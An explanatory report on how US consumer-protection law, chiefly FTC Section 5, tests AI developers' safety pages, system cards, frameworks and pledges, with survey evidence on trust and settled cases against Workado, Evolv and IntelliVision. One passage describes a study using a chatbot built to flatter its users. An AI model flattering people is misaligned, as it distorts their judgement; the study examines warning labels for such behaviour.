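# AI developers' safety pages and voluntary commitments, and how consumer-protection regulators treat them

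## What developers say about safety, and how the law tests a statement for deception

AI developers publish web pages on how they protect users and technical documents that report tests of new models, and their executives make safety pledges to governments. Much of this began voluntarily. Readers use it to decide whether to trust a product, which brings it under consumer-protection law in the United States. That law forbids businesses to mislead the people who buy or use what they sell. The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". States have similar statutes, which their attorneys general usually enforce. In 2026 several states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over statements about safety, and that autumn the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic.

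Section 5 of the FTC Act has no provisions specific to AI. The FTC asks the same questions about a chatbot developer's safety claims that it has asked for decades about claims for other products, such as tyres and mouthwash.

### Five kinds of statement

A safety page is the section of a developer's website where the company tells the public how it keeps its products safe. Its readers are mostly parents, ordinary users and journalists. Such pages tend to mix statements of value with descriptions of practice, so outsiders can check some sentences more fully than others. For example, they can check a stated minimum age but not a sentence about caring for young people.

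In feature announcements, which reach much the same readers, developers say that they have released or will release a protective tool, such as parental controls or an image filter. These statements are the easiest to test from outside, because a journalist can open an account, switch the tool on and try to get around it. But usually only the developer has figures on how often the tool fails across millions of conversations.

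A system card, published with a new model, describes the developer's tests, the risks they found and the safeguards the company added. Researchers, business customers and officials read it. Few ordinary users do, but they may learn of its claims through the news. The figures are often precise, and outsiders can rerun some of the tests on the released model, but they cannot rerun tests on unreleased versions or confirm that the card reports every test.

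Safety frameworks have an even more specialised readership. These are developers' published policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. The companies mostly promise to add particular protections if a model has particular capabilities. Outsiders have little to check until a model has those capabilities, and they may have to rely on the company to tell them whether it does.

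The last kind, the voluntary commitment, is a promise about conduct that no law required the company to make. The audience is often a government and the press, as with the pledges seven companies made at the White House in 2023. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, pointed out that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies leeway in such pledges. It also thought some pledges were concrete enough to enforce at once, including the promises to test for listed risks and to report a system's limitations publicly.

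The same statement can appear in several of these places, and its legal force is the same in each. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the FTC told companies that sell access to language models that they must keep their commitments to customers wherever they made them, including in promotional material and terms of service.

### The three steps of the deception test

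The FTC (1983) set out the test in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee that condensed decades of decided cases. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency still uses the test. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

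The regulator first works out what the company told people. The meaning of an express claim comes from its words. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the nature of the claim and of the transaction. Listerine's label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The Commission held that the two phrases together amounted to a claim that the mouthwash cured colds, though neither did on its own. If the wording alone does not make the meaning clear, the agency needs outside evidence of how consumers read it, such as a survey or expert testimony.

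A company can also mislead consumers by leaving information out. The FTC's statement covers half-truths, which are literally accurate but create a false expectation because they omit a qualification. It also says that not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would have helped consumers. It is therefore harder to show that a developer deceived consumers if it published nothing about a risk than if it published something reassuring but incomplete. Offering a product for sale does, however, imply that the product is fit for its purpose.

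Under the second step, a company is not liable for unreasonable readings of its claims. The FTC's example is that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker is not liable for their mistake. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. When a company aims a statement at a particular audience, the FTC judges it as a reasonable member of that audience would. The FTC's 1983 letter lists children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples of such audiences. The FTC could therefore judge an announcement about teenage accounts as a reasonable parent would, as a reasonable teenager would, or both.

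Materiality is often the easiest step for a regulator in a safety case, because the FTC presumes it for express claims, for claims that significantly involve health or safety, and for claims the seller knew or should have known were false. A company may rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. Some implied claims carry no presumption, and the agency promises special caution with those. Once the FTC has shown materiality, it need not prove injury separately, because it takes both to mean that consumers would have chosen differently had they known the truth.

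The regulator must show that the statement was likely to mislead, but none of the three steps requires proof that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. Intent can still help the regulator's case, because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended it.

### Substantiation, puffery and disclaimers

A claim can break the law even if nobody shows it to be false. In a separate policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, because such a claim implies that the company has grounds for it. A company that writes "tests prove" must therefore have the tests. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in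 the field would expect.

Later evidence does not undo the violation, though the agency may consider it when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order to seek. Approval from an industry body does not automatically protect a company either, which matters for AI because developers often refer to standards that they or their peers wrote.

The standard is higher for safety features. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence, meaning evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The cases behind this standard concern physical products, such as braking devices and dietary supplements. It is unsettled how the standard would apply to a classifier meant to detect signs of distress in a chat, but a developer's impression that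 the classifier works well would plainly not meet it.

Advertisers need no evidence for puffery, which is praise too vague or too obviously exaggerated for ordinary people to take seriously. ANA (2024), the trade association of American advertisers, notes that the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. In the FTC's example, a seller advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC answered that the phrase added credence to the seller's other exaggerated claims.

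The line between puffery and a specific promise came into dispute for AI companies in July 2026, when the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about developers that steer their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal quotes the companies' own marketing as evidence that they promised the best answer possible. Sayyed (2026) objected in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that much of the quoted language, such as "Meet your thinking partner", is puffery. Sayyed argued that if the agency believes consumers take a specific promise from such taglines, it should produce surveys or consumer testimony for each company and claim.

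Sayyed seems right on this narrow point, since the 1983 letter calls for outside evidence when an implied claim is not clear from the words. But the objection does little to help a developer whose safety page makes concrete claims, and Sayyed accepts that the traditional analysis applies "without modification" to express, falsifiable claims about what an AI system can do.

Companies often qualify a claim with a disclaimer, but the FTC gives disclaimers limited weight. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. In a case about a grocery chain's advertisements, an examiner found that few readers, if any, would bother to read the fine print. The agency has been more lenient where readers could not miss the qualification. It once accepted that the text of a contest advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody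 could enter the contest without reading the text. By that logic, a warning that a parent must read before switching on an alert should count for more than the same warning on a help page.

### When a promise about the future deceives

Many safety statements are promises, and the FTC has long treated failure to keep a promise as deceptive, even though a promise is neither true nor false when a company makes it. The 1983 letter cites sellers who guaranteed "immediate and prompt" delivery but did not consistently provide it, and others who did not honour maintenance or money-back guarantees.

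The FTC has applied this principle to online privacy policies, which tell users what a company will do with their data. By Kelley Drye's count, it has used Section 5 to hold companies to those policies in hundreds of cases. More recently, according to MediaPost, the FTC alleged that GoodRx, a prescription-discount service, and BetterHelp, an online therapy service, passed on people's data for targeted advertising after promising to keep it confidential. AI safety is a close comparison because in both fields the public cannot see what happens inside a company and has to rely on what the company writes.

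Other cases concerned schemes that companies had voluntarily joined or claimed to have joined. Under Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, American companies promised to follow certain principles when handling Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply, and it has also challenged claims to follow the advertising industry's self-regulatory rules. Although companies made these claims voluntarily, the claims had to be truthful, and Kelley Drye applies the same reasoning to AI pledges. European law has a similar effect through an express rule on codes of conduct.

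Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, which weakens them as precedents. A settlement shows what the agency was willing to allege and what a company was willing to sign, and it binds no other company. Many of the privacy promises were also simpler than those in a safety framework. Whether a safeguard was "appropriate" to a model's capabilities is much more open to dispute than the factual question of whether a company shared email addresses with an advertiser.

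### Unfairness

Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which the regulator can challenge even if the company made no statement. The FTC (1980) described the test in another letter to Congress, which later wrote the core of it into the statute. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to the letter, a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Unwarranted risks to health and safety count. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, though it might in an extreme case where tangible injury is clearly demonstrated. This limit could matter for chatbots, since some of the harms people attribute to them begin as distress or dependence.

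Unfairness can therefore apply to a dangerous product even if its maker said little. It also requires more proof of harm than deception does, and the FTC's current leadership has read it narrowly. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, dissented in 2024 from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that a general-purpose tool's potential for misuse was not enough. He has sounded more willing to act on deception. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that Ferguson told lawmakers the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims.

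### Who enforces, and what they can obtain

An FTC case usually starts out of public view. The agency's consumer-protection staff can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena but can also require a company to answer questions in writing (FTC, 2025). If the Commission then has "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, it can bring a case before an administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Many companies settle by signing a consent order, which binds them without an admission of liability. The public has thirty days to comment before the Commission decides whether to make the order final.

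The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that a deceptive advertisement does not normally bring a civil penalty by itself, but breaking an FTC rule or a consent order can. The FTC (2025) raised the maximum penalty to $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), still gave that figure in July 2026. Facebook, for example, settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012 without a fine, but in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty for breaking the resulting order. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* cites that penalty as a result of the FTC's enforcement powers.

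The Commission can seek penalties for a company's first violation if it has already ruled in a litigated case against another company that the practice is unlawful, and the company had actual knowledge that the practice was unlawful. To establish that knowledge, the Commission typically shows that it sent the company a copy or synopsis of the ruling. The notice on substantiation serves this purpose, so a company that received it and then advertised a safety feature without proper evidence could face a penalty for its first violation.

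Refunds for consumers are also hard to get. For years the FTC obtained money from first-time violators by going straight to federal court, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). In an ordinary deception case, the FTC must now obtain an administrative order and then file a second lawsuit to seek money. In that lawsuit it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, so the company's state of mind, which is irrelevant to liability, becomes partly relevant to whether the FTC can recover money.

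State attorneys general have what Kelley Drye calls "virtually identical authority" to the FTC's over false and misleading statements. Some state laws are based on the federal one, including North Carolina's, which was modeled on Section 5; early decisions there established that courts should take guidance from federal law (Sawchak 2012). The remedies differ more. State statutes commonly let an attorney general seek an injunction, restitution and civil penalties in court without an earlier order. California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, allows up to $2,500 per violation. That is far below the federal maximum, but it is available from the first case, and a claim that reached millions of users may involve a great many violations. For a developer with no FTC order against it, a state suit may well be the larger financial risk.

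### Three sentences put to the test

In this hypothetical example, a developer publishes three sentences: "safety is central to our mission", "we monitor every internal test", and "parents are alerted when a teenager is in danger". The company has halved its safety team, its monitoring system missed one internal test in twenty, and its alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's. Even for those parents, the alert system misses a third of the conversations that trained reviewers consider dangerous.

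The first sentence makes no claim that anyone could prove false, because "central" has no measure and a company with half the staff could still say it. A regulator would probably have to treat it as puffery or opinion and not pursue it, with two possible exceptions. An opinion is actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, so internal messages in which executives dismissed safety as a nuisance could support a deception case. And if the sentence appears above the other two on the same page, it may make them more convincing, as "electronic miracle" did for the claims about the antenna.

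"We monitor every internal test" is an express statement of fact, and a single unmonitored test makes it false. The regulator needs no survey to establish what "every" means. It would also ask what records the company held when it published the claim. If nobody had checked whether every test was monitored, the claim lacked a reasonable basis, even if the monitoring later turned out to be complete.

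Falsity is easy to show here, but materiality is open to argument, so the company's better defence concerns who reads the sentence and whether it matters to them. In a system card, the likely reader is a researcher or a business customer, who may understand "monitor" to mean automated logging. On a safety page, a member of the public might picture a person watching. The regulator starts with a presumption that the claim is material, because it is express and concerns safety. The company would reply that somebody choosing a chatbot for homework or recipes doesn't think about how the developer supervises unreleased models, and it might bring a survey to prove this. The regulator could answer with evidence from customers who chose the product because they believed the developer was careful.

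The company can call the alert sentence true because some alerts do go out. But a reasonable parent could take it to mean that the system recognises most dangerous situations and that the alert needs no setting up, and the regulator has to succeed on only one of those readings. Leaving out the need to link accounts makes the sentence a half-truth, and a note in the help centre would probably not cure that. Because the sentence is a claim about a safety feature, the company also needs scientific evidence, gathered before launch, of how well detection works. A miss rate of one in three would be hard to reconcile with the unqualified wording.

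The company has almost no argument that the sentence about alerts is immaterial. Parents may rely on it when deciding whether to allow the product, and those who do allow it may supervise less closely. The FTC's test covers reduced supervision too, because material information can influence conduct other than a purchase. An unfairness claim is also conceivable if a teenager came to serious harm, since a parent who trusted the alert had little reason to take other precautions. The monitoring sentence would not support an unfairness claim without evidence that the gap in monitoring injured consumers.

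A cautious lawyer would soften the wording. "We aim to monitor our internal tests" is very hard to prove false, but it tells the reader little. Softening protects the developer less when the claim is about alerting parents, because the FTC looks at the overall impression, and a parent may still read "we work to alert parents when a teenager is in danger" as a promise to alert them. It is safer to state beside the claim that parents must link the accounts first and that the system misses many cases.

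## Whether safety statements change public trust

The online privacy policy is the best-documented parallel to an AI safety page. Many Americans have taken the existence of a privacy policy as a promise that the company won't share their personal data, even though a policy can permit extensive sharing. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) brings together six national surveys of internet users, five from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School and one from Pew Research Center (2014). Each included a question about a false statement of what a privacy policy means.

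| Year | Survey | People who gave an answer | False statement about a site with a privacy policy | Share who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Annenberg | 1,155 | It will not share my information | 59% |
| 2005 | Annenberg | 1,257 | It will not share my information | 71% |
| 2009 | Annenberg | 842 | It cannot share without my permission | 73% |
| 2012 | Annenberg | 1,228 | It cannot share without my permission | 65% |
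| 2014 | Pew | 1,034 | The company keeps everything confidential | 54% |
| 2015 | Annenberg | 1,399 | It will not share without my permission | 63% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure, which makes the error look more common than it was. Pew Research Center's own figure for 2014 was 52%. In the three surveys with nearly identical wording, about 62% of all respondents made the error in 2009, 53% in 2012 and 58% in 2015. These are still majorities, but they don't show the steady decline seen in the table.

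Turow explained in an interview with Pew that many people never read the policy and "simply look at the label". People who misread the label were also more satisfied with their privacy protection. In both 2009 and 2012, 62% of them agreed that existing laws and company practices protected privacy reasonably well, compared with 44% (2009) and 40% (2012) of those who understood the label. This is only a correlation, and a trusting temperament could explain both answers. Turow and colleagues nevertheless call the label deceptive and proposed that the FTC reserve it for sites that do not share data without permission.

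Some readers may likewise infer from the existence of a safety page that the product is safe, but the surveys don't show this. The surveys measured what people think the phrase "privacy policy" means, and did not compare how people behaved on sites with and without a policy. Unlike "privacy policy", which sounds like a promise of privacy, the term "system card" promises nothing to someone who has never heard of one. Public attitudes may also have changed. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) describes people who admit they don't understand what companies do with their data and feel helpless to control it, which sounds more like resignation than confidence.

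### Labels, seals and warnings

Experiments can show whether an assurance changes trust, because researchers decide who sees it. The results for AI are mixed, and many of the effects are small.

The study that comes closest to testing a developer's praise for its own product is about car AI. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 online participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change those judgements, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Warm language may therefore improve people's general impression of a product without changing how they judge its specific actions.

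Other researchers have tested certificates from outside bodies. For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. They found that labels for audited AI raised trust and willingness to use it, particularly where the stakes were high. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered online study for *In seal we trust?* and found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except that people who trusted the issuing institution trusted the system more. Participants most wanted formal verification, although they understood seals for it least.

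In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found that differences in assurance had almost no effect on trust. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had a robo-advisor with no assurance, another had one certified by an agency, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. The proof ought to have been the most convincing assurance, because formal verification shows that a property holds for every possible input. Participants' ratings changed substantially after they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

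A certificate's initial effect on trust may also fade as people use the system. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations, reports that certification raised trust and made people less vigilant before they used the system, but that the effect faded once they had seen it perform. The effect may not fade for emergency safeguards, because a parent may never see an alert system perform before it is needed.

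One explanation for the mixed results is that a seal helps a product people doubt, but adds little past a "tipping point" where they already find the product trustworthy. Older research on online shops also has mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that one lead researcher found no effect of labels on trust, then found a strong one years later.

None of these experiments compared a company's own claim with an outside audit of the same product, so it remains unclear how well people distinguish the two. The finding about trusted issuers suggests that the source matters to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several other industries in which auditing made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels for AI-generated content, distinguishes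 labels that anyone can declare from signals that are costly to fake. A safety page is mostly the first kind, unless a regulator penalises false statements.

Unflattering disclosures tend to lower trust, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also reports that when researchers labelled AI-generated images, participants became more willing to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images. A developer's list of known risks might similarly lead readers to assume there are no others, though this is a guess from a rather different setting.

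People who trust a chatbot less do not necessarily rely on it less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a chatbot that flattered its users. They saw either no label, a notice that it was an AI, a warning about the flattery, or a warning about its effects. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals and performance, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings had even less effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

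### Whether trust follows quality

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used a small artificial market to test whether information helps people choose good AI systems. Each of the 330 participants made thirty decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones were usually wrong. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

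Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, but one in three of the bad systems also scored high because it had done well in testing, though it would do badly elsewhere. How much trust a high score justified therefore depended on how many systems were bad. With three bad systems out of ten, eight systems had a high score and seven of those were good, so a high score meant a good system 88% of the time. That figure fell to 67% with six bad systems and 25% with nine. Readers face much the same problem when a developer truthfully publishes its best test result, except that they don't know how many bad systems are on the market.

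Even with this partial information, participants used the scores to avoid bad systems. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when nearly every system was bad. Another group of 30 faced nine bad systems and one good one, with full information that let them identify the good one every time. They still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, and earned roughly a fifth less than they could have by always delegating. So trust followed quality much more closely when people chose between systems than when they decided whether to use AI at all.

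Participants in the experiment had an easier task than real users do. They saw accurate scores side by side and learned after every decision whether it was correct. Someone comparing two chatbots' safety pages has the sellers' own descriptions instead of scores, and rarely finds out whether a safeguard would have worked.

### What people say about companies and rules

The largest recent survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. More people believed in the systems' technical ability (65%) than in their safety, security and ethical soundness (52%). In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence that big technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, would develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 84% in emerging economies.

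The same survey found that 83% would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurances were in place, such as monitoring of its accuracy or clear accountability. Of the eight kinds of assurance, assurance by an independent third party had the least support, at 74%. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* cites American polling in which the public preferred independent expert evaluation to companies' self-assessment and even to direct government testing. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the first is about what would make people trust a system and the second is about who should test it. Either way, the experiments with seals are a reason to discount people's predictions about their own trust.

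Support for government regulation of AI is broad, and many people evidently also want the industry to regulate itself. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% said AI needs regulation and 43% thought existing safeguards were adequate. When asked who should regulate AI, 69% accepted government or existing regulators and 65% accepted the industry itself.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had an advantage of 12 percentage points, while government authority beat private self-regulation by only about three. People seem to care much more about whether AI is safe than about who makes the rules. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government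 authority, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by companies.

### Informed choice or safetywashing

Economists expect disclosure to help because, if buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs little, good sellers will disclose and buyers will grow suspicious of those who stay silent. A company that publishes a promise also risks its reputation by breaking it, because journalists and customers can hold the company to it. Erlei and colleagues point to restaurant hygiene grades, which improved kitchens' practices and moved customers towards the cleaner ones. Inspectors award those grades, however, and where nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier foods tended to use them while others often did not. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concluded that AI companies'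 pledges need a means of public verification to influence what the companies do.

Critics fear "safetywashing", a term modelled on greenwashing, in which a company's safety publicity earns it more trust than its conduct deserves. They argue that reassuring statements are easy to make and that outsiders can check few of them. If readers respond more to the existence of a document than to its contents, a careless developer can earn as much trust as a careful one, and the careful one gets no reward for its effort. Users may also take fewer precautions. The privacy surveys support the claim about readers, and the drop in vigilance before people used a certified system is consistent with the claim about precautions.

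The experiments also complicate this argument, because if seals and even proofs barely change trust, safetywashing may not work very well. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that public scepticism about safetywashing is rising. But that scepticism also makes it hard for a developer with good safeguards to get credit for them.

The usual reply is that outsiders should check the claims. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that such reviews would make companies more likely to follow their own frameworks, reassure governments and the public, and improve the reputation of companies that volunteer for them. This seems right for governments and business customers, who can read a review and act on it. Ordinary users are less likely to respond unless they already trust the reviewer. Present evidence supports the hopeful view for specific claims that somebody has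 checked and the safetywashing critique for general, unchecked ones.

### What this means for materiality

No published study appears to have tested whether a real AI developer's safety page, system card or safety framework changes what people believe or do. A regulator often does not need such a study, because express safety claims are presumed to be material. The lack of evidence matters more when a claim is only implied or when the company tries to rebut the presumption.

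A company in that position could cite the studies in which assurances hardly changed trust. A regulator could answer that participants in those studies were imagining an investment or looking at a generic seal on an unfamiliar product. The average effect could also be small even if the effect is large among parents deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot. Either side could get better evidence without much difficulty by showing a few hundred parents the page with and without the disputed sentence, then asking whether they would let their child use the product and how closely they would supervise it.

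## Settled cases over AI accuracy and safety claims: Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado, NGL and Pieces

In 2024 and 2025, regulators settled five cases that turned at least partly on a specific claim about what an AI product could do. None of the companies developed large general-purpose models, and all five settled before a court ruled on the claims. The settlements still give a good idea of what evidence a regulator expects behind such a claim, and the Workado order is the most detailed.

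### Workado and the 98 per cent claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado said on its website that the tool was 98% accurate, and in places 98.3%, for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also described the tool as "Trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". A limited version was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 Workado sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

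According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a publicly available model, the RoBERTa-academic-detector, which Workado had neither built nor trained. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from the other AI systems that Workado named.

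The students tested the model on texts it had not seen in training and posted the results online. Workado took its 98.3% from the results for academic text. On non-academic text, which is closer to the marketing copy that Workado's customers submitted, the model at best classified 74.5% of texts correctly, counting human and AI-written texts together. The FTC found that the model correctly identified just 53.2% of the non-academic texts that an AI had written.

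A customer who believed the advertisement would have expected about two mistakes in every hundred texts. The tests suggest at least 25 in a hundred for a mixture of ordinary texts and about 47 in a hundred for texts written by AI, so the model evidently did much better on human writing. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, since 95.8 and 53.2 average 74.5. Most of its errors would then have been AI texts labeled as human.

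The FTC blurred this difference in its publicity. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin toss would also have wrongly flagged half of the human texts. The agency was more careful in the complaint, where it made the comparison for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected. The comparison is fair for that customer. Even the more generous figure of 74.5% is far below 98.3%.

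The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 covers any Workado product that is supposed to detect AI-generated content, including images. Before making a claim about how well such a product works, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence, the substantiation standard also used for other products. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. Workado must have it each time it repeats the claim, so a test that was sufficient at launch may not be two years later.

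The company must also keep records that would allow an investigator to reconstruct each test. These include:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and metrics
- the test data, its sources and how many items of each kind it contained
- how Workado processed the test data, and whether it processed the training data the same way
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
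- the reasons for thinking that the test data suits the way customers will use the product
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results.

Workado's main error was to apply a result for research abstracts to marketing copy. The requirement to explain why the data suits the expected use addresses that error. For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on that claim.

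Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order did not require it to pay anything. The company had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, and violating it can bring civil penalties.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, replying that Workado's evidence could include independent tests but that the order was already adequate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a summary of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Customers therefore cannot demand to see Workado's evidence, although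 the FTC can.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sold its Evolv Express walk-through scanners to more than 800 schools in 40 states. According to the FTC, the company claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) quotes Evolv's marketing claim that visitors could walk through without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets".

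In October 2022 someone stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife at a school whose Evolv scanners had reportedly failed to detect the knife. Officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC objected that Evolv had implied schools could have both reliable detection and a quick, undisturbed entrance. But a setting that caught more weapons also stopped more students with laptops and binders.

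A second charge concerned a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi. Evolv had described the centre as "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compared the 25-page public report with a 52-page version that reached the trade publication IPVM by mistake. In the longer version, the scanners caught most guns but only 58% of knives. For AI developers who cite outside evaluators, this charge may be more relevant than the one about knives. A developer could deceive readers with accurate test results if it called the evaluator independent but helped decide what the evaluator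 published.

On 5 December 2024, a federal judge signed the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Under the order, Evolv may make claims about ten subjects, including weapons detection, false alarms, labour costs and test results, only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv can still advertise any ability that it can prove, although some coverage described the order as an outright ban and the digital-rights group EFF asked what the company had left to sell.

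Evolv also had to give some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. The offer covered schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after more than 45 days of use. Presumably these schools had seen enough of the product not to rely on the advertising.

The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could require the cancellation right. The agency had gone straight to federal court, where since the *AMG* ruling it can obtain an injunction but not money. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the cancellation right, arguing that it amounted to undoing contracts and compensating customers. Ferguson considered it lawful because it stopped schools' future payments without refunding past ones, but thought it was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

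Evolv paid no fine and disagreed with the allegations. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC had challenged only old marketing materials and not the "core efficacy" of its products. Evolv said the schools that could cancel brought in about 4% of its recurring revenue. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman found several districts that intended to keep their scanners, though a fund affiliated with the publisher held Evolv shares. They also obtained figures from a Maryland county where support for the system was strong despite many false alarms. Scanners there raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans (nearly one in four), and 123 of those alarms (about one in 270) were for weapons.

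A school that has already installed scanners and trained its staff faces a different decision from one that is still comparing products. Such loyalty is therefore weak evidence that a company's claims never mattered to customers, though the company could use it to argue that.

### "Zero" bias and "world class" moderation

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face-recognition software that it said had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company had no tests to support its claims about bias and accuracy, and insufficient tests to support its claim about photos and videos. The training images showed about 100,000 people, and IntelliVision had used software to generate variants of those images.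 Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) adds that the company's algorithms did not rank in the top 100 in tests by the US standards institute, NIST.

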